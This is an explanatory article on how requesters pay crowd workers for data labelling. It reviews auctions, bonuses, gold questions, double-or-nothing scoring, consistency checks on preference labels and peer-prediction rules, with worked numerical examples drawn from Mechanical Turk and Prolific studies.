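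All this evidence comes from proofs and simulations. The auction buys everything from a single seller, so it suits a developer choosing between labelling companies better than a requester who wants several people to check each photograph. The seller also has to trust the buyer to run the test fairly. In the model, the buyer keeps the data even when the seller fails the test, which would give a dishonest buyer a reason to fail every seller. Mechanical Turk's workers faced a similar risk when requesters rejected their work.

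### Why are auctions rare on labelling platforms?

Singer and Mittal noted in 2013 that most crowdsourcing platforms didn't let workers state their costs, and Prolific still doesn't. The technical obstacles are small, since Mechanical Perk added bidding to Mechanical Turk using ordinary tasks and bonuses.

A more likely obstacle is the time bidding takes. If a worker needs 30 seconds to look at an example and decide on a bid, that time is worth 6.7 cents at $8 an hour. This is more than the worker would earn from a 5-cent label, but it is negligible if the bid covers 200 photographs. Microtask workers often move between small jobs, so they would have to bid repeatedly, sometimes without getting any work.

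The second experiment suggests that losing bidders may not come back. Singer and Mittal designed their rule with this in mind, so it starts hiring early. Many other methods for buyers who meet sellers one at a time turn away the first arrivals and use their bids only to learn the price. Buyers could also pay people to bid, but the experiment paid 3 cents per bid, as much as the fixed-price group earned for a whole task.

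Careless workers can also win with low bids. Gold questions can catch some of them, but at an extra cost. A requester who rejects bad work after the auction gives honest workers a reason to bid higher, to cover the risk of not getting paid.

People with several accounts can also manipulate auctions. Suppose the online rule sets the next price using a budget of 100 cents and earlier bids of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 cents. The price would be 20 cents. If someone adds a bid of 25 cents from a spare account, each of the four lowest bids is at most a quarter of the budget, and the price rises to 25 cents. The same person can then return under another account and collect the higher price. One false bid among hundreds would hardly matter, but the earliest prices depend on only a few bids. In their experiment, Singer and Mittal counted each internet session as a new worker, though they acknowledged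 that this didn't guarantee a different person.

For simple labelling, an auction may not be worth these difficulties, since a well-chosen posted price can do about as well as the best auction. In the pie-chart simulations, a few dozen bids were enough to find a stable price, so a requester could probably auction a small first batch and post a fixed price for the rest.

Dayama and colleagues similarly consider posted prices suitable for simple tasks that cost workers very little, and auctions better for specialised tasks whose costs are hard for the requester to guess. The time spent bidding also matters less when a job is worth hundreds of dollars. But specialised work usually attracts fewer bidders, and a truthful auction becomes expensive when the runner-up's offer is much worse than the winner's. In the example with Asha and Bram, the buyer's combined cost of error and payment was 41%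 higher than if the buyer had known Asha's cost and paid only that.

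## Does higher pay buy better labels?

A requester whose pay already attracts enough workers can offer more in the hope of getting more careful work. Later experiments found that extra pay does improve some kinds of work, although early ones suggested it would waste money. The later experiments also found that the extra pay costs less when requesters give it only for good work.

### More pay, more work

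In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published the best-known of the early experiments. They had workers on Mechanical Turk put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. The pictures were taken two seconds apart, so slow traffic made the task hard. They assigned each worker one of three pay levels and a level of difficulty, and let people do as many tasks as they wanted. In a lecture reported by The Penn Gazette, Watts described a "very clear, linear relationship" between pay and the amount of work people did. But higher pay had no measurable effect on accuracy.

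Mason and Watts also asked workers what they should have earned. Their answers were systematically higher than their actual pay but rose with it, according to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013). Workers seemed to use the offer as an anchor for judging what the job was worth. If someone paid 5 cents thinks 7 would be fair, and someone paid 10 cents thinks 13 would be, both feel underpaid and neither has much reason to try harder.

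A simpler explanation, which Yin and colleagues also give, is that workers on a fixed piece rate earn most by doing each task just well enough and moving on to the next. (The Penn Gazette describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, but Yin and colleagues describe it as a fixed reward per task.)

The method of payment mattered more than the amount. Mason and Watts compared a piece rate with a quota, under which workers earned nothing until they had finished a whole bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less money. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, adds that workers completed fewer tasks under the piece rate. A quota gives someone who has done eight tasks out of ten a strong reason to do the last two. It is also harsh on workers who stop at eight, because they earn nothing, and their unpaid work may account for some of the saving.

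### A bonus for finding more errors

Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result with a different task in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They inserted 20 spelling errors into articles of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to find and correct them. After accepting the task, a third of the workers were told nothing about a bonus, a third were told they would get an extra $1 whatever they did, and a third were told they could earn the $1 by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found.

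Workers in both extra-pay groups found about 1.3 more errors on average than those without a bonus. But the unconditional payment brought the cost to $1.50 per worker. The conditional one brought it to only $0.97, because just under half the workers earned it. Each additional error found therefore cost about 77 cents with the unconditional payment and 36 cents with the conditional one.

Even at 36 cents per extra error found, the conditional bonus may be worse value than hiring a second proofreader. The bonus added 47 cents to the average cost of a proofreader, and a second one would have cost 50 cents. If each proofreader finds half of the 20 errors, and they miss errors independently, the second will find five that the first missed. In practice both would tend to miss the same difficult errors, but the second only has to find about 1.4 new ones to be better value. Ho and colleagues didn't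 test this alternative.

A follow-up experiment varied the share of the errors found by others that workers had to find to earn the $1. Requiring 25% worked about as well as requiring 75%, although the result for 25% was not quite statistically significant. Requiring 100% gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought it was impossible and gave up.

The wording of the standard also mattered. The article contained 20 errors, so 25% was at most five, yet workers told to find 25% found 1.9 more errors than those told to find five. The "five errors" group also found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. Workers given an explicit low target may have realised how little they needed to do, whereas those given a percentage had to guess.

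A 5-cent bonus did little for quality. Larger bonuses helped more, but each extra cent added less as the bonus grew. For bonuses between $0 and $1, workers found an average of 1.4 more errors per extra dollar.

### Effort-responsive tasks

Ho and colleagues then tried bonuses on three other tasks, all with a base payment of 50 cents and a possible bonus of $1.

| Task | Is more time linked to better work? | Does the bonus help? |
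|---|---|---|
| Find spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors per minute | Yes |
| Say whether two images are identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Transcribe handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribe heavily accented speech | No | No |

The image experiment split 800 invited workers into four groups and showed each group only its own offer. Everyone judged 20 pairs of images, half of them identical. Raising the fixed pay from 50 cents to $1.50 improved accuracy. Announcing the extra $1 as a surprise after workers had accepted the task also improved accuracy, but no more than offering $1.50 from the start, which counts against the idea that people were working harder out of gratitude. A $1 bonus for getting 80% of the pairs right beat all the other schemes.

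The 220 workers who transcribed handwriting had little room to improve, because those without a bonus were already 95.2% accurate. On the harder of the two images, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

Without a bonus, workers on the speech task got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Ho and colleagues tried bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% and 90% with a total of 400 workers, and none made a significant difference. The group with the 85% target did better than the control group on 52 of the 97 words and worse on 44, about what chance would produce. Workers probably couldn't make out the words they got wrong, however often they listened.

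Proofreading and comparing images are effort-responsive tasks, meaning people do them better when they try harder. A bonus can only increase effort, so it is wasted on work that people already do well or can't do any better. Deciding whether a clear photograph shows a poodle is probably too easy for a bonus to help, and naming a rare breed depends mainly on knowledge. A bonus is more likely to help with marking every dog in a crowded park, because a second look often reveals one that the worker missed.

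Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters run a small pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus. The requester scores the work and plots each worker's score against the time taken. If slower workers do clearly better, a bonus may help, and the requester can decide whether the improvement is worth the cost.

The pilot is cheap but can mislead. Skilled workers may be both faster and more accurate, which would hide the benefit of taking more time. Careful workers may be slower, but accurate for reasons other than the extra time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation, and it comes from only four tasks. A requester with enough workers could get a more reliable answer by asking a random half of them to recheck their work before submitting it.

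### Why can fixed pay improve quality?

The effect of the unconditional extra dollar is harder to explain, since workers would seem to get it however badly they did, unless the requester rejected their work. Ho and colleagues tested whether the risk of rejection mattered by promising some proofreaders their pay if they found at least one error. There was always an error in the first few lines, so the promise made payment almost certain. With the promise, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. The promise made no significant difference to workers who could earn a bonus for quality.

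Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

p × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q).

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses, which may be wrong.

Suppose a worker would need 25 cents to make up for the extra effort of being careful. She expects the requester to approve all careful work and 80% of careless work. Being careful would also raise her chance of a bonus from 20% to 60%.

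| Offer | Expected gain from being careful | Worth 25 cents of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10 cents | No |
| 50 cents, approval guaranteed | 0 cents | No |
| $1.50 | 30 cents | Yes |
| 50 cents plus a 5-cent bonus | 12 cents | No |
| 50 cents plus a $1 bonus | 50 cents | Yes |

The higher fixed payment works because a worker has more to lose if the requester rejects her work. Guaranteed approval removes that risk. A worker who would need only 5 cents extra to work carefully would do so for an ordinary 50-cent payment, but not once approval is guaranteed.

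The model fits the main results, but Ho and colleagues designed it after seeing those results and inferred workers' beliefs from the quality of their work. Because the model lets those beliefs vary freely, it could fit many other results. Its most useful prediction is that raising fixed pay will do little to improve quality where workers don't expect rejection.

### Why did earlier experiments disagree?

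Most studies of pay on Mechanical Turk found no link with quality, according to *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021). In one of them, by Buhrmester and colleagues, lower pay slowed recruitment but left data quality about the same. Ho and colleagues point out that the tasks in several of these studies were easy, so workers did them well even for low pay.

That can't be the whole explanation for Mason and Watts's result, because Watts called the picture-sorting task quite difficult. Ho and colleagues suggest that the task's extra instructions may have made clear to workers what they had to do to get paid. If workers had less doubt that their work would be approved, higher pay would have had less effect. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by running the same task with and without the extra instructions.

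Other studies used bonuses that were too small or had no group without a bonus for comparison. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 incentive schemes in 2011 and saw little benefit from bonuses for quality, but they offered only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. Yin and colleagues offered between 4 and 32 cents on top of 1 cent and found that the size of the bonus made no difference. Every worker was offered a bonus, so even the smallest one may have been enough to get their best effort.

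Averages can also hide differences in how workers respond to pay. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites later work by Yin and Chen in which very engaged and very disengaged workers barely responded to money, while those in between did better work for more pay. A bonus may therefore do little to improve labels if the requester has already screened for careful workers.

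### Raising or cutting the bonus

Yin and colleagues found that changing the bonus partway through a job affects quality. They gave workers two tasks of the same type in a row, each with its own bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. In one experiment, workers had to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and in the other they had to find five differences between two pictures.

Workers offered a 32-cent bonus for both tasks did no better than workers offered 4 cents for both. When the bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents, workers' click counts improved by 49 more than those of workers offered 4 cents both times. When the work was finding differences between pictures, the extra improvement was only 0.3 differences. Smaller increases led people to spend longer looking but had no significant effect on how many differences they found.

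Large cuts did more damage on the picture task. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 cents lost 0.76 differences compared with workers who kept the higher bonus. They also lost 0.62 compared with workers who had been offered 4 cents from the start, although both groups had the same bonus for the second task. A requester who offers a generous bonus and then cuts it may therefore get worse work than one who offers a low bonus from the start.

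These effects are probably larger than a requester would see in practice. Yin and colleagues told workers about each bonus just before the task, and excluded the roughly one in five who later couldn't say correctly whether the bonus had changed. The experiment also ended after the second task, so it can't show how long the effect of a raise lasts.

### Paying by the task, the minute or the mark

Most experiments on pay vary the size of a piece rate. Mao and colleagues instead compared three ways of paying about the same hourly amount. They used data from Planet Hunters, a project in which unpaid volunteers examine graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of a star. The researchers had added simulated dips to some of the graphs, so they knew what people should find.

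Mao and colleagues first set piece rates that would pay $4.80 an hour if workers behaved like the volunteers. But workers paid per mark drew nearly two marks on each graph, compared with 1.25 for volunteers, and earned about $11 an hour. The researchers cut both piece rates and started again with 356 new workers, who examined over 17,000 graphs.

The table shows precision (the share of a worker's marks that were real dips) and recall (the share of real dips that the worker marked).

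| Payment | Seconds per graph | Cost per 1,000 graphs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | $37 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | $33 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | $46 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Unpaid volunteers | – | $0 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Workers paid by the minute were the slowest and most precise, but each graph cost 40% more than at the per-graph rate. A requester paying per graph could therefore have collected 14 answers for the price of ten paid by the minute. Paying by the minute may not be the better choice if a second worker would catch the dips the first one missed.

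Paying per mark seems the worst of the three for precision, because it rewards people for marking things that aren't there. The difference might have been larger without a limit of eight marks per graph. Mao and colleagues also made everyone spend at least five seconds on each graph and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity, so the results apply to payment schemes with some protection against abuse.

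Many workers said they stopped because they weren't sure they were doing a good job. Some feared their work would be rejected, while others seemed to care about giving the requester good data. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that workers on fixed pay still behave as though quality matters.

In a field experiment reported by Fest, piece rates greatly increased output without reducing accuracy, even though workers could have worked carelessly. High and low piece rates had similar effects on output, unlike in Mason and Watts's experiment.

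The volunteers did about as well as the paid workers overall, and their accuracy fell less as the dips became harder to see. Some volunteers were keen amateur astronomers, whereas the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The gap was larger in a more recent paper, *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025), which studied edits to Drafty, a public table of computer science professors, in spring 2023. Unpaid visitors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate as those of paid Prolific workers for hard-to-find information, and 1.5 times as accurate for information that required specialist knowledge.

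This doesn't mean that paying people makes them less accurate, because visitors to a table of computer science professors are likely to know something about the field, and those who edit it have chosen to. Wallace and colleagues found that the most accurate contributors, in both the paid and unpaid groups, cared about whether a task was interesting and helped others. For a specialised dataset, finding people who already know and care about the subject may improve quality more than offering a bonus.

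### How well do these results hold up?

The classic experiments date from 2009 to 2015 and took place on a marketplace that has closed. They were also short. Ho and colleagues' image task took less than nine minutes on average, so it is weak evidence of how someone who labels data for months would respond to a bonus. Newer guidance still relies on this work. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of methods for measuring agreement between labellers, cites a 2011 experiment for its advice that bonuses depend on task difficulty and clear criteria.

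In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers reported that higher pay and bonuses both led them to put in more effort. Their main worry about bonuses was whether the requester would pay them, so a bonus from an unknown requester may be worth less to them than its stated value. One worker said very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

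A more recent test found little benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters working without AI help were 67.3% accurate with no bonus and 68.9% accurate with a bonus for accuracy. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of several percentage points. It is hard to tell whether these raters were already doing their best or the bonus failed to motivate them.

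A larger planned experiment could help settle the matter. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics experiments, describes recruiting about 3,000 people on Prolific for tasks that include data labelling. The researchers will randomly vary the base payment (low or high) and the bonus (none, low or high) to compare their effects on the same tasks. They will also vary whether participants face measures to discourage AI use, since people offered a bonus for accuracy may try to earn it by asking a chatbot.

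## How can a requester pay for accuracy when it knows only some of the answers?

A requester has to measure accuracy to pay a bonus for it. This was easy in the proofreading experiments because the researchers had planted the spelling errors themselves. A requester buying labels knows few of the answers in advance, so it usually bases the bonus only on the questions it can check, called gold questions. As long as workers can't tell which questions are gold, they have a reason to take care over all of them.

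### How many gold questions are enough?

In the dog job, a gold label costs 6 cents including the fee, the same as any other label. Adding ten gold questions to every 90 ordinary photographs would add about 3,333 labels and raise the cost of the job from $1,800 to $2,000. Someone reliable also has to supply the answers. An expert who earns $30 an hour and takes a minute per photograph would add $50 for 100 gold questions, though the requester can show the same ones to many workers.

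With only ten gold questions per worker, luck strongly affects who earns a bonus. Suppose the requester pays a bonus for at least nine right answers. A worker who labels 90% of photographs correctly gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9%, and exactly nine right with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 38.7%. She therefore misses the bonus more than a quarter of the time, even though her accuracy is what the requester asked for.

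| Gold questions | Pass mark | 90% accurate worker fails | 70% accurate worker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 40 | 32 | 1.5% | 11% |

Lowering the pass mark to eight makes the good worker less likely to fail, but it also makes the bad one more likely to be paid. Using 40 gold questions reduces both errors. But if one question in ten is gold, a worker has to label 400 photographs to answer that many, and many leave long before then.

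Workers can also learn which questions are gold, because ordinary photographs never come back to the same worker but reused gold ones do. If each batch contains ten gold questions drawn at random from a pool of 50, a worker's second batch will include, on average, two she has already seen. She can then take care over the repeats and rush through the rest. Workers learn much faster if they share what they have seen. Ten workers who have each done one batch will together have seen about 45 of the 50 gold questions.

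Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, partly because workers can attack a small set more easily. They also mention an older remedy, in which software makes new gold questions by altering data that people have already labelled.

### Double or nothing

If the bonus is a fixed sum for each correct answer to a gold question, a worker who can't identify a dog's breed loses nothing by guessing, and her guess goes into the dataset. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a bonus that gives her a reason to skip the question instead, by clicking an "I'm not sure" button. Each correct gold answer doubles the bonus, a skipped gold question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong gold answer cancels it.

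With three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents.

| Answers to the three gold questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three correct | 80 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

Suppose a worker's other gold answers have brought her bonus to 20 cents, and she is deciding whether to answer the last gold question. If she skips it, she keeps the 20 cents. If she is 60% sure of her answer, giving it is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 cents on average, so she should answer. If she is only 40% sure of her best guess, as can happen with several breeds to choose from, answering is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 cents on average, so she should skip.

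The comparison comes out the same however large the bonus already is, because a correct answer always doubles it. The worker also doesn't need to know which questions are gold, because her answers to the others don't affect her pay.

A requester can set the threshold, T, at any level of confidence. Each correct gold answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, and a worker with no wrong gold answers earns M × Tˢ, where M is the maximum bonus and s is the number of gold questions she skipped. For a yes-or-no question, T must be above one half, since everyone is at least 50% sure of one of the two answers. When Shah and Zhou asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, each correct gold answer raised the bonus by 50%, so the threshold was two-thirds.

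They also designed a version in which workers state how sure they are. In their dog-breed task, a correct answer marked "absolutely sure" doubled the bonus and a wrong one reduced it to zero. At the lower confidence level, a correct answer multiplied the bonus by 1.66 and a wrong one by 0.67. With these numbers, a worker earns most by skipping when she is less than about a third sure, choosing the lower level between one-third and two-thirds, and choosing "absolutely sure" above that.

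### Why does one wrong answer cancel the whole bonus?

Shah and Zhou started from a much milder condition, "no free lunch", under which a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment. They proved that only one rule meets this condition and also makes workers answer when their confidence is above T and skip when it is below.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two gold questions and a minimum payment of zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, or the rule would put the threshold in the wrong place. So, whatever she did on the other question,

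T × (pay if correct) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

Now suppose she got the other question wrong. If she skips this one, her only attempted answer is wrong, so she gets nothing. The left side must then also be zero. Since payments can't be negative, she must get nothing even if she answers this question correctly, so one mistake cancels the bonus. If she has made no mistakes, the "pay if wrong" term is zero, so a correct answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip.

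Shah and Zhou proved that a payment scheme can't work if it pays nothing to a worker who skips every question. A worker who was unsure about all of them would have nothing to lose by guessing.

Requesters who drop the "no free lunch" condition can, for example, add up separate rewards, paying a third of the 80 cents for each correct gold answer and half of that for each skip. This also gives workers a reason to skip when they are less than 50% sure, but it pays far more for useless work. A worker who clicks at random among four breeds would earn 20 cents on average, compared with 1.25 cents under double or nothing. One who skips everything would earn 40 cents instead of 10. Shah and Zhou proved that no rule with the right incentives pays random clickers less than double or nothing does.

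### How did it work on Mechanical Turk?

Shah and Zhou ran nine tasks on Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013, including identifying dog breeds and flags, reading licence plates and transcribing short audio clips. For each task, 35 workers received an ordinary bonus for each correct gold answer, 35 had the skip button and the double-or-nothing bonus, and 35 had the version with confidence levels. Each task had between two and eight gold questions.

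Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and in most tasks they cost the same or less. But skipping leaves the requester with fewer labels. To check whether the final answers were still better, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers to vote on each question in the five multiple-choice tasks. The groups with a skip button made fewer errors in most cases, often no more than half as many.

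These large improvements can't all be credited to the payment rule. Workers on the ordinary bonus had no skip button, and many of those who had one might have used it honestly however they were paid. The maximum bonus also differed. For dog breeds, it was 56 cents under the ordinary scheme and about $1 under double or nothing. An experiment that gave everyone the button and the same maximum bonus would show how much the rule itself adds. Until then, the results are better evidence for offering a skip button than for paying double or nothing.

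Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect people to fully understand the rule after a few minutes, and they argue that its guarantee matters more in the long run, when workers have had time to look for ways to exploit a payment scheme.

### What if a good worker slips?

One objection to the rule is that a worker who gets a single gold question wrong loses the whole bonus. Someone who answers every question and is right 95% of the time has a 14% chance of losing it with three gold questions, 30% with the seven used in the dog-breed task, and 40% with ten. Shah and Zhou write that using more gold questions makes payments less variable, but for a worker like this it can make the bonus less predictable. With an ordinary pass mark, extra gold questions reduce the role of luck.

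A worker who dislikes gambling may also skip questions that she should answer. If she is 60% sure and her bonus stands at 40 cents, answering is worth 48 cents on average, but she might reasonably prefer to keep the 40. Shah and Zhou extend their rule to such workers, though the requester would have to know how strongly they dislike risk. They also argue that risk aversion hardly matters in practice, because people do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day and their gains and losses average out. This argument is plausible for regular workers, but less so for someone who does one batch and gets nothing.

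Mistakes by the requester are more serious. If one of three gold answers is wrong, every worker who confidently gives the true answer loses the entire bonus, while a worker who skips that question keeps hers. A requester that uses double or nothing should check its gold answers carefully.

The rule also depends on workers knowing how sure they are. In simulations, Shah and Zhou found that letting workers skip questions still reduced errors even when workers somewhat misjudged how sure they should be. A photograph that many workers skip is probably hard, so the requester could send it to an expert.

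But skipping a question doesn't record what a worker does know. She may be certain that a dog is either a whippet or a greyhound without knowing which. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015), by Shah, Zhou and Yuval Peres, proposes letting her tick both. Each extra tick reduces the bonus by a fixed percentage, and leaving out the correct answer cancels it. If an extra tick costs 20%, a worker who is 70% sure of "whippet" and 30% sure of "greyhound" keeps 80% of the bonus for certain by ticking both, whereas ticking only "whippet" gives her a 70% chance of the full amount. If she were 90% sure of "whippet" and 10% sure of "greyhound", she would do better to tick only "whippet".

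### Checking workers when there is no right answer

All these rules assume that each gold question has one correct answer. When a developer wants to know which of two chatbot replies people prefer, careful workers may disagree with the requester's expert and with one another. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer reply A, and the expert's opinion is like a random draw from the same population. A careful worker then agrees with the expert 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time, so agreement with the expert is almost no evidence that a worker read the replies.

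*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many labels an expert would have to check on four real preference datasets to tell fully careful workers from less careful ones. On three of them, even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 labels per worker to reach a reasonable error rate. On the fourth, where one reply was usually clearly better, it needed far fewer. If a worker produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could mean redoing a few hundred of them, so the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

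One proposal is to compare each worker's answers with her own earlier ones. The requester picks a random subset of the items, shows each one to the same worker again later, and counts how often the two answers match. This method does not penalise a worker for preferring the less popular answer, provided she still prefers it the second time.

In one model, a worker gives careful attention to a share η of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. The number δ reflects how often careful workers change their minds. When a worker labels the same item twice, the two answers match with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful worker's answers match 95% of the time, and those of a worker who always tosses a coin match 50% of the time. At that δ, a worker whose answers match on 86 of 100 repeated items is probably paying attention to about 80% of them. If δ is really 0.2, the same score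 implies 90%, so the requester needs a good idea of how consistent careful workers are.

Adding 100 repeats to 1,000 items raises the labelling bill by 10% and requires no expert. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that checking work with repeats led to fewer mistakes than the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on the dataset where people's preferences were most evenly split.

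The weakness of paying for consistency on repeated questions is that it assumes careless workers answer at random. A worker who always picks the first reply will give the same answer every time. The requester can catch her by swapping the order of the replies, but this won't catch someone who always picks the longer one. Workers may also remember or write down their earlier answers, especially if matching them earns a bonus. Repeated questions are a good way to detect tired or distracted workers, but a requester who pays for consistency alone may get consistent answers from workers who aren't paying attention.

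### Should the bonus be all or nothing?

Whichever type of check a requester uses, it can pay an all-or-nothing bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark, or a graded bonus that rises with each check passed.

Suppose a worker can earn a $5 bonus for passing enough checks, and she lets her accuracy slip from 95% to 90%. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, her chance of failing rises from about 1% to 7%, which costs her 29 cents on average. With 100 checks and a pass mark of 80, she is almost certain to pass either way, and slipping costs her less than half a cent. Adding checks while keeping the pass mark at 80% has therefore reduced her incentive to be careful. If the requester instead pays $5 times the share of checks she gets right, slipping costs her 25 cents on average, however many checks there are.

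The requester can respond by moving the pass mark closer to the accuracy it wants. But a worker at that accuracy will then sometimes fail by bad luck, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to compensate. Liu and colleagues show that this extra pay depends mainly on how much a worker's pay varies by chance. With a graded bonus, good and bad luck increasingly cancel out as the number of checks grows. Some risk always remains with an all-or-nothing bonus, because workers ease off until they are close enough to the pass mark for the risk of failing to matter.

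Liu and colleagues compare each bonus with an ideal contract, in which the company can observe a worker's care directly and pay for exactly that. With n checks, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a graded bonus, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), for an all-or-nothing one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 25% of its previous size with a graded bonus and about 44% with an all-or-nothing bonus. They also prove that no other way of paying can improve on the 1/n rate.

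Earlier work by Mira Frick and colleagues found that all-or-nothing bonuses approach the ideal exponentially fast. Their result differs because their workers could choose only among a few separate levels of effort. Such workers can't ease off slightly, and a large number of checks can detect a drop to the next level. Liu and colleagues' assumption that workers can take slightly more or less care seems closer to how people label data.

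The rates apply to large numbers of checks and don't give the size of the shortfall, so they don't show which bonus is better with only ten gold questions. They also depend on workers disliking risk. If workers care only about their average pay and payments have no lower limit, a graded bonus reaches the ideal with any number of checks. An all-or-nothing bonus is easier to explain and sets a clear standard, but for a worker who labels thousands of items, a graded bonus looks like the better default.

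### Gold questions for preference labels

A requester can still use gold questions for preference labels if it chooses pairs of replies on which nearly everyone agrees. Liu and colleagues set two conditions in their paper on golden questions. The answer should be highly certain, so that a careful worker doesn't lose her bonus over a matter of taste. The question should also look like all the others, so that workers can't recognise it and save their effort for it.

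To find such questions, the requester uses a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score chatbot replies. The model estimates how likely people are to prefer one reply in a pair to the other, and the requester takes the pairs for which this probability is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth with probabilities furthest from 50%.

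Liu and colleagues then tested the questions on Prolific with 90 workers. Each worker chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 workers, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line that identified each as an attention check and specified which reply to select. The researchers measured the workers' accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

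| Type of gold question | Accuracy of workers who passed | Accuracy of workers who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly marked | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions distinguished good workers from bad ones better, as Liu and colleagues expected. An openly marked check shows only whether someone read that one question. But the 4.1-point advantage is less than a third of a question per worker, and with 45 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. Two gold questions are also very few. A worker who is right 90% of the time would miss at least one 19% of the time.

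Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-looking questions influenced workers' behaviour more. The experiment can't show this, because every worker was offered the same bonus. It tests whether gold questions can identify careful workers, but not whether basing pay on them makes workers more careful.

The seven other questions also had fairly clear answers, since Liu and colleagues needed to score them. In a real job, many pairs would be hard to judge. The most certain pairs might then stand out, for instance because one reply is obviously dangerous, and a worker could earn the bonus by judging only those carefully. When a reward model chooses the gold questions, a worker whose answer differs from the model's also loses money even if the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest using the model to shortlist questions and having human experts make the final selection.

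## How can it pay for honest work when it knows none of the answers?

A requester with no gold questions can only compare workers with one another. The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two people when they give the same label to the same image. Suppose they have to say whether each image shows a cat, and 80% of the images don't. Two workers who always answer "no cat" match on every image, so they get paid for all of them without looking. Two careful workers who are each right 90% of the time match on only 82% of images (0.9² + 0.1²), so they earn less even though they do more work.

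A worker with an honest partner still does best by being honest, because answering "no cat" every time would match that partner on only 74% of images. But if both workers are lazy, neither gains by starting to look at the images. Paying workers according to how their answers relate to other people's is called peer prediction, and much of the research on it is about making lazy agreement pay less than honest work.

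### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed deducting the agreement that would have happened anyway. In its simplest form, the rule works as follows:

1. Take an image that both workers labelled. Give each of them a point if their labels match.
2. Take another image that only the first worker labelled and one that only the second labelled. Deduct a point if those two labels match.
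3. Convert the points into money at a rate high enough to cover the effort of looking.

| What both workers do | Match on the same image | Match on different images | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer "no cat" at random 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Label honestly and are right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Label honestly and are always right | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

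Two perfect workers match on different images 68% of the time, because both images lack a cat 64% of the time (0.8²) and both have one 4% of the time (0.2²). In general, two honest workers average 2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h) points, where p is each worker's accuracy and h is the share of images with a cat. A worker who ignores the images averages zero whatever the partner does. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays workers more.

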